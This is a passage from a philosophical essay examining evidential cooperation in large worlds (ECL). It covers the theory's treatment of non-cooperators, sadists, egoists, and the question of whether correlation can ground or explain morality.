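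Gloor suggests that updateless agents might be able to skip this step, and gives the example of sharing a pizza with his brother. Ordinarily they would take half each, but suppose Gloor is much hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had made an agreement before they knew who would be hungrier, they might have given the hungrier one the larger share, as a utilitarian would. So the less the cooperators take their own positions into account, the more their agreement resembles utilitarianism.

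However, Gloor doubts that people can reason this way about ECL, because they have no true "original position", or starting point of ignorance. Most already have a rough idea whether their values would do well. Someone who commits because she expects to benefit can't infer that agents who expect to lose will commit too. For people like us, then, ECL supports a contract more than it supports utilitarianism.

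Evidential cooperation would be a contract between people who already have values. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, Gloor gives the example of encouraging people who are unsure of their values to benefit existing value systems rather than spend time on philosophy. That could work for a few people, but a person who never came to value anything would have no reason to cooperate, and others could do nothing for her in return.

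### Those who cannot cooperate

Oesterheld describes Alice, a causal decision theorist who would defect even against her own copy. She isn't a cooperator, so ECL gives nobody a reason to help her for her own sake, however much she can suffer. The same is true of young children, animals, and the many philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld cares about all of them, and concludes that who matters morally is very different from who matters under superrationality.

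The usual reply is that non-cooperators count if cooperators care about them. In the example with ten people, policy B is better for each cooperator by her own values if she gives the tenth person's welfare more than a fifteenth of the weight she gives her own. If the compromise is based on an equally weighted sum of the cooperators' values, B is still chosen even if only one cooperator cares, as long as she gives the tenth person's welfare more than 0.6 times the weight she gives her own. Since many people care about children and animals, these groups could get a good deal of protection.

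But that protection depends on what cooperators want. If none of them cared about animals, ECL would provide no objection to treating animals cruelly. Kant's theory has a similar problem. As Garthoff observes in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, it bases human moral standing on rational capacities, such as the ability to recognise reasons as reasons, which makes it hard to explain duties to animals. Still, Alice has those capacities, so Kant's theory covers her. Under ECL, no one would have to consider her for her own sake until she changed her mind about decision theory, which is a strange basis for moral standing.

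### Sadists

The compromise also includes wishes that most people would refuse to count. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, the other player is a machine that wants only paperclips and doesn't care whether people die. Both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, though defecting may seem right even if the machine cooperates. A sadist is a worse partner because she wants others to suffer, but she is also a cooperator if she reasons about correlation as we do.

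If a sadist wants only more suffering and Mara, the suffering reducer, wants only less, they have nothing to trade. But suppose sadists also want statues of themselves. Mara might put one up on her moon because doing so is evidence that distant sadists are sparing some of their victims. Few people would object to that. But suppose the sadists care most about the suffering of one rare kind of victim, and one such person lives near Mara. If the correlation were strong enough, torturing that person could be evidence that distant sadists were sparing a thousand others, which would make the exchange worthwhile by Mara's values.

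Other cooperators' values would usually prevent this. If the torture were worth 100 to the sadists and set back each of a thousand other value systems by 1, an equally weighted compromise would rule it out. But the victim would then be safe only because the total losses outweighed the sadists' gain, not because she had a right not to be tortured. Cooperators can't just exclude sadists either, because excluding agents you find repugnant is evidence that agents who find you repugnant are excluding you. Harsanyi left sadism, envy and malice out of his utilitarian sum, arguing that morality rests on goodwill and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige you to help him hurt another. This argument doesn't carry over to ECL, because ECL doesn't start from goodwill.

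### The wrong kind of reason

Someone who follows ECL may do the right thing for the wrong reason. Oesterheld quotes Yudkowsky's example of two philosophers. The first says you should be selfish because selfish people do more good for society, and the second says you should be altruistic because nice people end up happier. The first seems to be the real altruist, since he appeals to what is good for everyone. By this standard, an egoist who cooperates because of ECL isn't an altruist.

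For the same reason, Oesterheld rejects Drescher's claim to have derived an "ought" from an "is". An egoist in sixteenth-century Spain would have been wise to behave like a devout Catholic, because her neighbours punished people who didn't. She would have adopted new rules, but only to get what she already wanted. In his view, cooperating because of ECL is likewise a means to an agent's existing goals.

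ECL might change how an agent sees herself, but she can think of herself as deciding for a million similar agents without caring about any of them. When Gloor describes ECL as "identifying with" one's decision algorithm, and not only with one's own experiences and goals, he means this as a way of predicting the consequences of a choice.

The objection has less force against Mara, who really cares about people who suffer. Only her support for art and beauty is instrumental, and it isn't obvious that morality requires her to value beauty for its own sake. But that support depends on the correlation between her decisions and those of art lovers. If she learned that no art lover reasoned as she does, ECL would no longer give her a reason to spare the crystals.

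### Can it move an egoist?

An egoist who cares only about her own life gains nothing from what distant agents do. To give her a reason to cooperate, a supporter of evidential cooperation would have to show that her choices are correlated with those of people who can affect her. Oesterheld doubts that such correlations matter much on Earth. There are too few people here for weak correlations to have a large combined effect, and people rarely face a one-shot dilemma with someone they know to be very similar to them. They usually deal with each other repeatedly, which already gives a sensible egoist a reason to behave well.

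He also describes a stranger proposal, by Paul Almond, that could appeal to an egoist who thinks she may be living in a simulation. If her civilisation simulates many worlds and treats their inhabitants kindly, perhaps even giving them an afterlife, that is evidence that similar civilisations do the same, and one of them may be simulating her. She would then have a selfish reason to be kind, but only towards beings she can simulate, and only if she accepts several further premises about simulations.

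### Does it explain the morality people already have?

Correlation might have helped to produce people's concern for others, even if it can't justify that concern. Oesterheld imagines a planet where near-copies of the inhabitants regularly appear and play donation games with one another. Those who win more get more copies, so creatures that cooperate with their near-copies would spread at the expense of those that always defect. Earth is a little like this, because children resemble their parents in genes and upbringing.

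Drescher thinks people already take such links into account without a theory about them. In a 2009 study by Fischer that Oesterheld cites, players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperated more if they thought the other player was likely to make the same choice. That fits Drescher's view, but the players may have decided to cooperate first and then hoped the other player would do the same. Oesterheld points out that evolution could also have produced cooperation more simply, by giving creatures an inborn tendency to help others like themselves.

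Correlation probably explains little of ordinary morality, and an egoist who followed ECL would only be imitating morality. ECL offers more to people who already want the world to go well but disagree about what that means. It gives each of them a reason, based on her own values, to respect aims she doesn't share, which is part of being moral. But ECL can't be the foundation of morality, because it has to assume that people already care about others.
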